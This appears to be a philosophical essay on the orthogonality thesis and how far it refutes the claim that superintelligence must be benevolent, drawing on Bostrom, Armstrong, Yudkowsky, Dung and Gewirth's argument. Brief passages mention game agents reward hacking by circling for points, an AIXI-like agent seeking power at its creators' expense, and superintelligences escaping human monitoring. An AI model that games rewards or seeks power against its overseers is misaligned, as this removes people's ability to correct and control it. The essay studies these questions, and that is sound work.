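# Which versions of the claim that intelligence implies benevolence does the orthogonality thesis defeat?

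## What the orthogonality thesis says and what it leaves unsaid

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what the agent ultimately wants. A brilliant machine could devote itself to curing disease or to making paperclips. A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. People who worry about advanced AI cite the thesis mostly in reply to the hopeful argument that such a mind would be wiser than humans and therefore good.

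The inference from intelligence to benevolence has some plausibility, since a mind better than ours at everything else should also be better at moral reasoning. Dung reconstructs the argument this way in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* before arguing against its conclusion. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who named the orthogonality thesis, accepted much of this reasoning in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He counted "general wisdom" among the things at which a superintelligence would excel, and thought that, to the extent ethics is a cognitive pursuit, such a mind could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking. But he added that its designers would have to specify its original motivations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the thesis's best-known defenders, believed in 1997 that intelligence implies benevolence. He recalls in *The Sheer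 Folly of Callow Youth* that he assumed any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound by the answer.

### Intelligence, goals and goodness

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, the paper that introduced the thesis, uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean something like instrumental rationality: skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. This definition does not include any judgment of the ends. Bostrom illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he does not care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man may still plan superbly and so count as intelligent in this narrow sense.

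Some philosophers prefer a more demanding definition, under which an agent with unreasonable ends does not count as intelligent or rational. A superintelligence is then reasonable by definition, but the definition does not make anyone safer. Yudkowsky points out in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, that an agent able to build Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture a star's energy) has the same power whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

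A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Most people want money for what it buys, which makes money an instrumental goal. An agent can have a goal in this sense without having feelings or an inner life. *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong's longer defence of the thesis, counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this standard, a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among its goals.

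Benevolence is also a matter of final goals. A benevolent agent values the good of others for its own sake, so an agent that treats others well only because doing so serves its other goals is not benevolent. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) reports a talk in which Joshua Fox drew much the same distinction, between "axiomatic" and "instrumental" benevolence. The instrumental kind depends on other people's capacity to monitor, punish and reward the agent, and Fox worried that humans might have no such capacity over a superintelligence.

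Being moral also differs from being good for humans. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes a "human-friendly" machine from a "benign" one, which does whatever is morally best. Dung accepts that if humanity's extinction were morally good, a morally adequate superintelligence might bring it about, and adds that humans probably ought not to resist in that case. Few people who are comforted by the idea of a wise machine have that outcome in mind. Proving that a superintelligence would be moral would therefore not prove that people would be safe with it.

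### Bostrom's statement

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two perpendicular axes of a graph (hence "orthogonal"), on which each point represents a possible agent. His thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

The repeated "more or less" covers several caveats. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold complicated motivations. An agent may not count as having goals unless it integrates them with its decision-making, which takes processing power. If agents can modify themselves, some combinations of intelligence and goals would not last. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, for example, might not stay intelligent for long.

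Armstrong says more bluntly that the thesis is false if taken literally. His counterexamples include goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. An agent might also want to prove the Gödel statement for the smarter being it would like to become. A Gödel statement is a true sentence that a given formal reasoner cannot prove, so no gain in intelligence would let the agent succeed. He also sets aside goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult.

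None of these exceptions supports the inference from intelligence to benevolence. They depend on memory, self-reference and size, which don't separate kind goals from cruel or pointless ones. For example, they don't rule out the goal of making paperclips, because paperclips are easy to count.

The thesis is about which agents are possible, not how likely they are. In a footnote, Bostrom explains that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but that it does not follow that anyone could easily give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. He also writes that a machine that values nothing but the digits of pi is probably technically easier to build than one that values human welfare, but this is a judgement about engineering that needs separate support. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) carefully paraphrases the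 thesis as the claim that skill at finding means to ends, however great, "doesn't guarantee" that a system wants any given thing for its own sake.

Critics sometimes attack a stronger claim than the one Bostrom makes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the thesis as an absolute separation between intelligence and values, and objects that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. To refute Bostrom, a critic has to show that a mind with a different origin and different values is impossible. The objection doesn't show this, though it may be true of every organism that has ever lived.

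### Other wordings

The orthogonality thesis has several versions that are not equivalent. Armstrong defends a restricted one. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, provided the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer to the agent's intelligence. He drops the claim of free movement along the two axes of intelligence and final goals, which he thinks would be hard to define. He also ignores low levels of intelligence, because it is easy to make an agent less intelligent.

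Armstrong then considers two meanings of "can exist": that an agent could exist in theory, and that humans could build it, assuming they can build AI at all. He grants that his arguments do not prove the restricted thesis for agents humans could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. For those agents, he falls back on the weaker claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on final goals. The distinction matters because a paperclip maximiser that is logically possible, but that nobody could build, does not refute the claim that every superintelligence humans could build would be good.

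Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that, for any tractable goal, some possible agent would pursue it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own workings. He tests this by imagining aliens who offer humanity a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips, and a machine that simply wants them could be at least as good at it. The strong form rules out a reply that the weak form allows, that a paperclip maximiser could exist only as a handicapped mind that has to be kept from noticing how pointless its goal is.

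In 2016 Yudkowsky gave a shorter version of the thesis, which the economist Bryan Caplan quoted and answered on the blog EconLog. It combined four statements: intelligence can serve any compact goal, means-end reasoning can find the means to a freely chosen end, AIs are not "automatically nice", and "moral internalism is false". Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and assumed that the other statements meant roughly the same thing.

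Some forms of moral internalism are compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Moral internalists hold that judging an act to be right brings some motivation to do it, and a philosopher can accept some versions of this view while believing that paperclip maximisers are possible. On his reference page, which is more exact than his 2016 list, Yudkowsky says the thesis contradicts only "universalist moral internalism", the view that knowing what is right must motivate any entity that knows it. He adds that philosophers today usually mean something else by the term. Bostrom's version of the thesis assumes even less. He argues that even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to comprehend them. One can therefore accept the thesis as Bostrom words it without first settling a dispute in metaethics, which is not possible with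 the 2016 wording.

### What kind of claim is the benevolence claim?

The claim that intelligence implies benevolence has as many versions as the orthogonality thesis. The strongest, the necessity claim, is that every sufficiently intelligent agent must be benevolent. It has current defenders. *A critique of MIRI's "The Problem"*, a 2025 forum post, argues that recursive self-improvement, in which a machine repeatedly redesigns itself to be more capable, "necessarily leads" to what its author calls Superwisdom.

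The claim that intelligence necessarily implies benevolence is false if a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips is possible, even if none ever exists. Establishing that possibility takes much less than the full orthogonality thesis, which, as Dung notes, may assert more than the bare possibility of a superintelligence with bad goals. If half of all imaginable goals turned out to be incompatible with high intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would be false, but the necessity claim would still fail if even one of the remaining goals left out the good of others.

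The orthogonality thesis does not refute the claim that more intelligent agents are more likely to be benevolent. Even an actual short basketball player would not refute the claim that basketball players tend to be tall, so the mere possibility of one does not either. Dung concedes that his opponents' view, that a superintelligence would very likely, though not necessarily, have morally appropriate goals, is strictly compatible with the thesis, even if it goes against its spirit.

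The claim may also cover only machines made in a certain way. A counterexample must then be a machine made that way, and the thesis does not imply that one exists. Yudkowsky states the thesis as "there exists at least one possible agent" over the whole space of designs, and denies that it is meant to be true of every way of constructing agents. Bostrom's 2012 paper describes a case more favourable to the claim, in which a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit the original's motives and keep some of them as it grew more intelligent, though he warns that the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them.

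Large language models raise the question of whether AI inherits human values, even though developers don't copy a brain to make them. In pretraining, a network of adjustable numbers predicts the next fragment of each passage in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. After each prediction, the training procedure shifts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. Predicting what people write requires knowledge of facts, styles of argument, and what people praise and blame, so the resulting model can continue a text as a nurse or a swindler would. Reinforcement learning then narrows this range of behaviour. The model answers questions or carries out tasks, and human raters, a second model trained on their ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, scores the results. The procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Dung notes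 that commercial language models go through both stages. The human-data claim, the hope that these models inherit human values, rests mainly on pretraining. Reinforcement learning looks more like Bostrom's picture, since developers can train a system to excel at more or less any reward function, including a video game score. Dung leaves open whether developers would have the same freedom when training a superintelligence with broad real-world abilities.

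Another version restricts the claim to minds that grasp moral truth. Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks about them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will align with the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. A paperclip maximiser is a counterexample only if it knows the moral truth and remains unmoved. A defender can always reply that such a machine never really knew the moral truth, or was never a genuine moral agent.

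### From wiser to good

The inference from "it would be wiser" to "it would be good" requires three steps. Greater intelligence has to bring moral knowledge, that knowledge has to bring motivation, and the motivation has to be strong enough to govern conduct. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog post on Bostrom's later book, combines the first two steps in what it calls the "motivating belief objection". According to this objection, if certain true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them, and greater intelligence brings more true beliefs, then a superintelligence must have some goals and cannot have others.

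The claim that intelligence leads to moral knowledge assumes that there are moral truths and that a good planner would learn them. One can accept all of this and still hold the orthogonality thesis. Dung observes that a superintelligence could be the best in the world at saying what it ought to do, and at writing ethics papers, without caring about any of it. *Against Coercion* is sympathetic to the idea that moral truth would bring humans and machines together, but gives it only "a decent chance", because even if moral values are real, how anyone discovers them remains an open question.

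It is harder to show that moral knowledge motivates action. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines motivational internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgement has a necessary link to at least a minimal motivation to act on it. Externalism denies that the link is necessary. David Hume held that action always requires a desire as well as a belief. If he was right, moral knowledge alone would not motivate a superintelligence to act morally.

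A minimal moral motive may be too weak to determine what an agent does. A smoker who sincerely judges that she ought to stop may feel some pull towards stopping and still light another cigarette. Good conduct requires the moral motive to outweigh any competing desires, which may be very strong.

Bostrom welcomes Hume's theory but does not depend on it. Even if beliefs can motivate, high intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it, or the agent's standing desires might be strong enough to override them. An optimising system might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires. Anyone defending the necessity claim has to rule out all these possibilities for every possible mind. The tendency claim needs only that each link between intelligence and good conduct usually holds, and the thesis has no bearing on how often that is. But the probabilities multiply.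 If each of the three links held nine times in ten, given the ones before it, greater intelligence would lead to good conduct by this route about 73% of the time.

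## The claim that every superintelligence must be benevolent

The orthogonality thesis directly contradicts only one version of the claim that intelligence implies benevolence, the necessity claim that every superintelligence must be benevolent. Armstrong called this claim "surprisingly common" and wrote his defence of the thesis partly in reply to it. But Yudkowsky says he knows of nobody familiar with the more advanced arguments who thinks that capable AI systems automatically adopt human-friendly final goals. Both may be right, because many people who rely on the claim never state it. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an "unspoken assumption" that better performance makes a machine safer and more moral.

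A single possible superintelligence that isn't benevolent, even one that is merely indifferent, would refute the necessity claim, so refuting it doesn't require the full orthogonality thesis. Armstrong names two ways the thesis could fail. "Incompleteness" means that no superintelligence of human design could have goals from certain large categories. "Convergence" means that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness would defeat the thesis, but the necessity claim is true only if every goal that leaves out the good of others is unreachable. If every superintelligence came to care only about its own survival, for example, both the thesis and the necessity claim would be false.

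### Why stating the thesis is not enough

The necessity claim is that a superintelligence without benevolence is impossible. The orthogonality thesis implies that one is possible, so citing the thesis against the claim is close to simply denying it. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), which proposes adding a separate "wisdom layer" to AI systems, cites the thesis this way to show that wisdom differs from intelligence: "If intelligence implied wisdom, orthogonality would be false." The inference is valid, but anyone who believes that intelligence implies wisdom can accept it and conclude that orthogonality is false. *A rejection of the Orthogonality Thesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the idea that ethics does not emerge from intelligence as "just an assertion".

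Critics of the thesis can make a similar mistake. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) finds that modern language models agree with humans much more than with the machines of science fiction, and presents this as a challenge to the thesis. It isn't one, because examples of good machines, however many, can't show that a bad machine is impossible.

The thesis therefore needs independent support. Bostrom's remark that one can easily conceive of an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay gives it some support, but people can conceive of things that turn out to be impossible. For two thousand years, geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with ruler and compass, which is impossible.

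Yudkowsky argues from the number of possible minds. If a million bits are enough to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible designs, so the claim that no mind has a given property has that many chances to be false. He admits that this argument works for any property, including the belief that 2 + 2 = 5. Some possible mind probably does believe that, but it might be weak or damaged, and a sceptic can say the same of a mind that wants only paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks the two cases differ in what designs people can write out. Theorists can specify agents that reason well and accept any goal as an input, but nobody has a comparable design that reasons well and accepts any answer to 2 + 2.

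*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that a law tying intelligence to motivation may exist even though none is known. The formula relating mass to gravitational force would have looked wildly improbable to anyone who guessed it long before its discovery. Armstrong's 2012 draft has an aim modest enough to allow for this possibility. He wanted people who expect a clever machine to work out the right morality to give positive arguments for that view instead of treating it as the default.

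### An agent that accepts any reward

Armstrong begins with agents that are possible in theory. Anyone who can measure progress towards a goal can use that measure as a reward signal, a number that rises as the goal gets closer. He then needs an extremely capable agent that maximises whatever signal it receives. His main example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

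Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, explain how AIXI works. The agent acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again. It doesn't know what sort of world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could simulate and gives simpler worlds more weight at the start. If the shortest program for one world is ten bits longer than the shortest program for another, the first begins with about a thousandth of the second's weight. Each new observation then raises the probability of the worlds that predicted it. To decide what to do, AIXI compares policies, which are complete plans for responding to whatever happens, and chooses the policy π with the highest value of

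Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν)

Here the sum covers every world ν, w(ν) is the current probability of that world, and V(π, ν) is the total reward that policy π would collect in it. The formula has no term for what earns the reward. An operator could reward the agent for curing people or for poisoning them, and the agent would learn and plan in the same way.

Armstrong calls AIXI the theoretically best agent of its kind, but this is true only on average. Genewein and colleagues state that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more, though other agents may do better in particular worlds. AIXI's performance also depends on the starting weights given to those worlds. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent is convinced that it will never receive another reward if it departs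 from some arbitrary policy, so it may never learn to act well. But Armstrong needs only a very capable agent, not the best one, and this flaw would cripple AIXI whether it was rewarded for curing people or for poisoning them.

A defender of the necessity claim could fairly object that this approach assumes orthogonality from the start. The Legg–Hutter score, a measure of intelligence built on the same theory, is based on how well an agent earns rewards of every computable kind, so having good goals doesn't in itself raise the score. But this objection doesn't help the defender much. An agent with a high score would excel at tasks including science, persuasion and war, and it would be just as powerful if we called its ability something other than intelligence.

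A more technical objection concerns which goals AIXI can pursue. Armstrong's draft said that AIXI could maximise any utility function, meaning any rule that gives each outcome a score. A commenter pointed out that it can maximise only a signal that reaches its senses, and the published paper refers to a "reward signal" instead. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since extended AIXI to utility functions that score whole histories of what the agent does and perceives. They prove that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function, which means roughly one where a long enough stretch of the history fixes the score as closely as one likes. This excludes goals that depend on what happens infinitely often.

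These scores still depend on the agent's actions and perceptions, so convincing fake paperclips would score as well as real ones. Yudkowsky says it would not be easy to make AIXI care about creating real diamonds. AIXI on its own therefore doesn't establish the full orthogonality thesis.

AIXI is still a counterexample to the claim that every superintelligence must be benevolent, whatever reward it receives. If people rewarded AIXI for curing them, it would do so for the reward rather than out of benevolence. Wyeth and Hutter add that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense no matter which rewards they chose.

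AIXI, however, is only a logical possibility. Its calculation is incomputable, meaning that no program could carry it out exactly. Computable versions exist, but they require enormous computing power. Armstrong offers a second imaginary agent, a vast computer outside the universe that predicts the future and advises an obedient agent inside it, but it is no easier to build. Neither example refutes the narrower claim that every superintelligence that could exist in our universe must be good.

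### From an ideal agent to a physical one

To extend the argument to physically possible agents, Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like super-agent a goal G and asking it to design a machine that could run in our universe and would achieve G. With unlimited intelligence, the super-agent would find the most effective design. Whether that design works doesn't depend on who produced it, so it doesn't matter that the super-agent could never exist.

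This thought experiment proves less than it seems to. The most effective design for G might still be a poor one, and if no efficient machine could pursue G, then even a perfect designer would fail to produce one. Armstrong uses the thought experiment to show how much someone who denies the thesis has to believe. For some goal G, that person must hold that:

- no efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world;
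- a designer with that goal and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to make one;
- a highly motivated human society would fail too, even with a million years and enormous resources;
- a rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not achieve it by its own efforts;
- no alien society could do any of this either;
- no course of reinforcement learning could train an efficient agent to pursue G;
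- no evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce such an agent.

Armstrong says the later statements follow from the opening one and show how strong it is. They are therefore not seven independent pieces of evidence. Someone with a good argument that efficient minds must be kind could accept the whole list.

The statement about a human society pursuing G is the easiest to check against experience, and Armstrong thinks it conflicts with everything we know about human nature. If G is making paperclips, people could plainly organise to make a great many. But Armstrong allows them to be motivated by a threat, in which case they would make paperclips in order to survive. They would count as having the goal by his loose behavioural test, but paperclips would not be their final goal. To reach a conclusion about final goals, one has to add Yudkowsky's point that a mind that wants paperclips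 for their own sake should be at least as good at making them as a mind working for pay.

If G is conquest, no threat is necessary, because societies have pursued conquest willingly and skilfully. These societies are not quite counterexamples to the necessity claim, because Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence above the abilities of large human organisations, so even a very capable empire falls short. But a defender of the claim still has to explain why an ability that serves cruel aims well at the scale of an empire would stop serving them at a somewhat larger scale.

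### Minds that people could build

Humans might never be able to make some machines that are physically possible. Armstrong considers this problem next, starting with machines about as intelligent as people. One classical design has an explicit utility function and searches for the actions likely to score highest on it. If engineers can build such a machine, they can replace the function with a different one, so the thesis is trivially true for that design. But neural networks and people have no such replaceable part.

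For designs of that kind, Armstrong argues from the variety of human goals that people who could build a human-level AI could give it a goal similar to any that a person has ever had. The clearest case is a digital copy of a human brain, which could be a copy of a saint's or a serial killer's. Intelligence has not prevented humans from having bad goals. Armstrong's examples include Shirō Ishii, the microbiologist who ran Japan's wartime germ-warfare experiments on prisoners.

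Armstrong then extends the range of possible goals, starting from the fact that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task. An engineer could build a similar threat into a single machine, with a simple routine that measures progress towards a goal G and an intelligent part whose overriding goal is to avoid being erased by that routine. The routine needs only enough intelligence to recognise success. Engineers could also build an "anti-agent" devoted to frustrating somebody else's plans, or combine two agents that negotiate a joint goal. He concludes that these methods could almost certainly give a human-level AI any goal that humans can understand.

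None of this refutes the necessity claim directly, because a defender can set the threshold for "sufficiently" intelligent above any human. Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis looks most vulnerable here, since the process that produces a superintelligence, such as repeated self-improvement, might not be able to produce every goal. His main reply is that some builders would be aiming for bad goals. A cruel builder who suspected that intelligence leads to kindness would try everything available to prevent it, and the necessity claim implies that every such attempt must fail.

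He also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions, and does so accurately. A human-level machine with goal G could ask it what would follow from each available action and then choose the best one for G. Together, the two would make a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that Oracles are impossible, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. Genewein and colleagues report that most of the difficult computation in AIXI could in principle move into the part that makes predictions, which makes the combination a little more plausible, at least in theory.

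Some of Armstrong's other methods are less relevant to benevolence. In one, a moral AI agrees to serve G for a day in return for something very good afterwards. Its owners switch it off before they have to keep their side of the deal, and start a fresh copy the next morning. They would have a superintelligence that works for G, though its own final goals would always be kind. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly argues that people might trick or blackmail a superintelligence into giving harmful advice even if all superintelligences were benign. So the necessity claim could be true and people would still not be safe.

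Armstrong does not claim to have proved the orthogonality thesis for machines that humans could build, and a commenter on his draft described one way he could be wrong. A mind might need "philosophical ability", a talent for problems that are hard to state formally, to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that ability might lead every mind that has it to the same goal. Armstrong answered that he meant to show that such convergence is very unlikely, not that it is impossible. The commenter still thought "very unlikely" was too strong, because the minds we know of that use philosophical reflection to improve how they make decisions also tend to use it to choose their goals. In another reply, someone asked why this story sounds plausible for philosophical ability when it would sound absurd for mathematical ability. Neither side had much evidence, and showing that minds might converge on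 one goal does not show that every superintelligence must be benevolent.

### Whether efficient minds need particular goals

AIXI can serve any reward partly because it has unlimited computing power. Real machines don't, and *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this limit ties their abilities to their goals. An agent with one goal can learn good responses in advance and ignore features of the world that don't affect its reward. It therefore needs much less computing power than an agent that must be ready for any goal, which has to search for a new plan each time.

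The post gives a good reason to doubt that engineers could simply replace a finished mind's goal. But specialisation also helps agents with bad goals. A machine that had spent its whole training making paperclips would have efficient habits for making paperclips. The same reply applies to the objection about evolved intelligence in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, because the values that help an organism survive need not include the good of others.

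*The Obliqueness Thesis*, a LessWrong post, goes further, arguing that arguments from ideally rational agents fail to address the question. Perfect rationality takes too much computation in a complicated world, so every real mind relies on shortcuts, and its beliefs and values may not be cleanly separable. Learning can also change the basic categories in which a mind thinks. "Paperclip" is a natural category for a mind about as intelligent as a human, but it may be an awkward one for a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. If so, some goals fit some levels of intelligence better than others, and Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis is false.

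This is a serious objection to using AIXI as a model of real minds, but it doesn't show that every superintelligence must be benevolent. The same post rejects the idea that minds converge on a single set of goals as they become more intelligent, because even the theory of ideal rationality leaves the choice of utility function open. A mind that lost interest in paperclips as it became more intelligent could adopt another goal that gives just as little weight to people.

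If orthogonality fails, benevolent goals may be among those that powerful machines cannot keep. Yudkowsky reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives significant probability to only some goals being stable in powerful machines. One possible reason is that developers can adequately supervise only goals about a machine's own sense data. In comments on Yudkowsky's page, Christiano wrote that if orthogonality failed, it would be much more likely to fail for human values than for the goal of making paperclips. A defender of the necessity claim therefore has to show that a machine can efficiently pursue only benevolent goals.

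According to Dung, a critic who wants to undermine the thesis must show that an agent needs particular final goals in order to have or learn particular abilities. Dung's evidence to the contrary is that developers have a lot of freedom in choosing a reward function for reinforcement learning. This freedom has limits. For example, if rewards are too sparse, the system has little to learn from. But the reward doesn't have to make sense. Video-game systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing as their designers intended, even though the points no longer measured anything worthwhile.

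Dung's argument assumes that a system's reward function determines its final goal. Dung defends this assumption with an undemanding notion of goals, on which they are patterns in behaviour. But a trained system might instead pursue something that merely accompanied the reward during training. Developers would then have less control over its goals than Dung's argument suggests, but the accidental goal still need not be benevolent.

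Dung leaves the case of broad real-world abilities open because superhuman play in a video game is a narrow skill. If only some reward functions can produce broad abilities, then having such abilities does limit which goals a system can have. The argument may also fail for systems that learn without rewards, because it is harder to say what their final goals would be. In a short summary of the paper, Dung calls these positive reasons for the thesis "tentative" and says that most of the argument responds to objections.

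AI systems now have much broader abilities than the game-players in Dung's examples. Genewein and colleagues mention systems that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But developers train such systems on human writing and then reward them for useful work, so their success doesn't show whether an arbitrary reward, applied from the start, would have produced equally broad abilities.

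Defenders of the necessity claim need to show that every reward that can produce broad abilities must also produce benevolence. Incomplete evidence about which rewards can produce those abilities does not show this, but a few defenders have offered an argument. Armstrong cites András Kornai, who builds on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents.

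## The claim that some argument would convert any rational mind

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, hopes to make machines safe with a proof that Gewirth wrote for people. The proof is meant to show that logic alone commits everyone who acts for a purpose to respecting others. If it succeeds, a superintelligence that could follow it would have to accept its conclusion, much as it would have to accept that there is no largest prime number. Kornai writes that the argument, if free of errors, "will actually trump" the orthogonality thesis for machines able to understand it. An opponent has to find a mistake in the proof or explain how a very capable mind could ignore it.

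### Gewirth's derivation

Gewirth published the argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978), when few philosophers expected anyone to prove a moral principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, Alasdair MacIntyre compared belief in human rights to belief in witches and unicorns.

Gewirth wanted premises that nobody could refuse, so he began with the fact that people do things on purpose. A burglar breaks into a house because he wants what is inside, so the burglary is worth doing by his own standards. To succeed at burglary, or at anything else, he needs what Gewirth calls freedom and well-being. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced choices. Well-being starts with life, health, food and shelter. It also covers protection from theft and broken promises, and things like education and self-esteem that widen what a person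 can do.

Gewirth argues that any agent who thinks this through must accept each of these statements in turn:

1. I am acting for some purpose, which I regard as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve this purpose or any other, so they are necessary goods for me.
3. I must have freedom and well-being.
4. Other people ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being.
5. I have a right to freedom and well-being.
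6. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes, so every agent with purposes has it too.

Gewirth calls the right in statement 5 "prudential" because the agent claims it for the sake of its own projects. It becomes a moral right, which protects others as well, only in statement 6. From this he derives his supreme principle, the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to act in accord with the rights of the people they affect as well as their own. Agents must not interfere with other people's freedom and well-being, and must help people who can't secure these goods for themselves, provided that helping doesn't require a comparable sacrifice.

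An agent might try to stop at statement 5 by claiming its rights on narrower grounds, such as merit or race. A superintelligence might claim them on the grounds of its intelligence. Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, replies that such an agent would contradict itself. It would have to admit that it would have no rights if it were stupid. But a stupid agent also has purposes and needs freedom and well-being to achieve them, so it too must claim the rights. This is a good reply if the first five statements hold for every agent.

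Gewirth argues that every rational agent must hold that all agents have rights. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't strictly prove that all agents have them. His argument would still be enough for Kornai, who wants to know what machines will accept.

The conclusion also doesn't change an agent's final goals. A paperclip maximiser that accepted Gewirth's principle could keep making paperclips as its only final goal, so long as it made them without violating anyone's rights. It would be safe to live beside without being benevolent. Kornai does not suppose that machines will work for humanity's benefit, and he sums up what he wants from them with the medical maxim "first, do no harm". So the proof could succeed and the orthogonality thesis could still be true, though the thesis would be much less worrying.

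### From "I need this" to "you owe me this"

The weak point is the move from statement 3 to statement 4. Gewirth defends this move by supposing that an agent refuses to make it. If the agent denies that others ought to leave its freedom and well-being alone, it must accept that they may interfere. It must then accept that it may go without freedom and well-being, which contradicts statement 3.

This is a contradiction only if "must" and "may" belong to the same kind of rule. A goalkeeper facing a penalty must stop the ball if his team is to win, but he can consistently think that the striker may score, because the rules allow it. The philosopher Martin Golding objected to Gewirth along these lines, arguing that the "must" describes a need and the "may" a moral permission.

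Gewirth answers that both words are prudential. The agent is insisting on having what it needs, not just noting that it needs it. This answer may rescue the contradiction, but it weakens statement 4. If "ought" expresses only what the agent's own purposes require, other people can agree that the agent has every reason to want them not to interfere, and still have no reason to hold back. A striker, for example, knows that the goalkeeper wants him to miss, but that gives him no reason to miss. For the argument to work, an amoralist must be able to accept the "ought" in statement 4 out of self-interest, and by statement 6 the same "ought" must bind people who don't share the amoralist's interests.

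Nobody can opt out of needing life and liberty the way one can opt out of football, but even a need of this kind does not seem to commit a person logically to claiming a right. Teaching notes from Pomona College raise the question with the example of someone who needs a heart transplant to live. This patient could desperately want the only available heart and still believe, without making a mistake in logic, that it should go to someone else, though she might be unusually selfless.

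Golding also described an amoralist who neither claims rights nor denies having them, because he has no use for the word "rights". Gewirth had raised the same objection against himself, and he thought he could force the amoralist to use the word. If only one action will save the amoralist's life, he must think "I ought to do this". Gewirth infers that he must also think "I ought to be free to do this", and therefore "other people ought not to stop me". But the first "ought" is advice the amoralist gives himself, while the last is a demand on everybody else. He can take the advice, and fight anyone who gets in his way, without thinking that they owe him anything.

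Kornai had called for a version of the proof that a computer could check. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, produced one, which a standard laptop can verify in under a second. They were testing a method for formalising ethical theories and did not set out to defend Gewirth. To make the proof go through, they had to add premises that he had not stated:

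- If something is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. (This replaces Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can".)
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is not actually possible.

The first of these premises introduces into the proof an "ought" that isn't relative to anyone. Given that my survival is necessarily good for me, the premise implies that my survival ought to happen, and an amoralist would reject that inference. The premise about interference is odd too. Taken literally, it implies that if an incurable disease makes my well-being impossible, somebody must be interfering with me.

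The computer has therefore confirmed that Gewirth's conclusion follows from these premises, but the disputed step is now one of the premises. In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) treat the formal proof as achieving what Kornai had asked for in 2014. But he had asked for a derivation that needed no axioms beyond logic, so that no reasoner could reject it. A reasoner can reject the premise about goodness without rejecting any logic.

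### What a theorem can prevent

Kornai turned to proof because he thought no physical safeguard could be reliable enough. He estimated that protection against an existential threat allows at most one error in 10^64 logical operations, while the best physical measurements are accurate to about twelve digits. Mathematics offers firmer limits, since no machine, however intelligent and whatever its goals, can use a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. Kornai hopes to bind machines to ethical principles "the same way".

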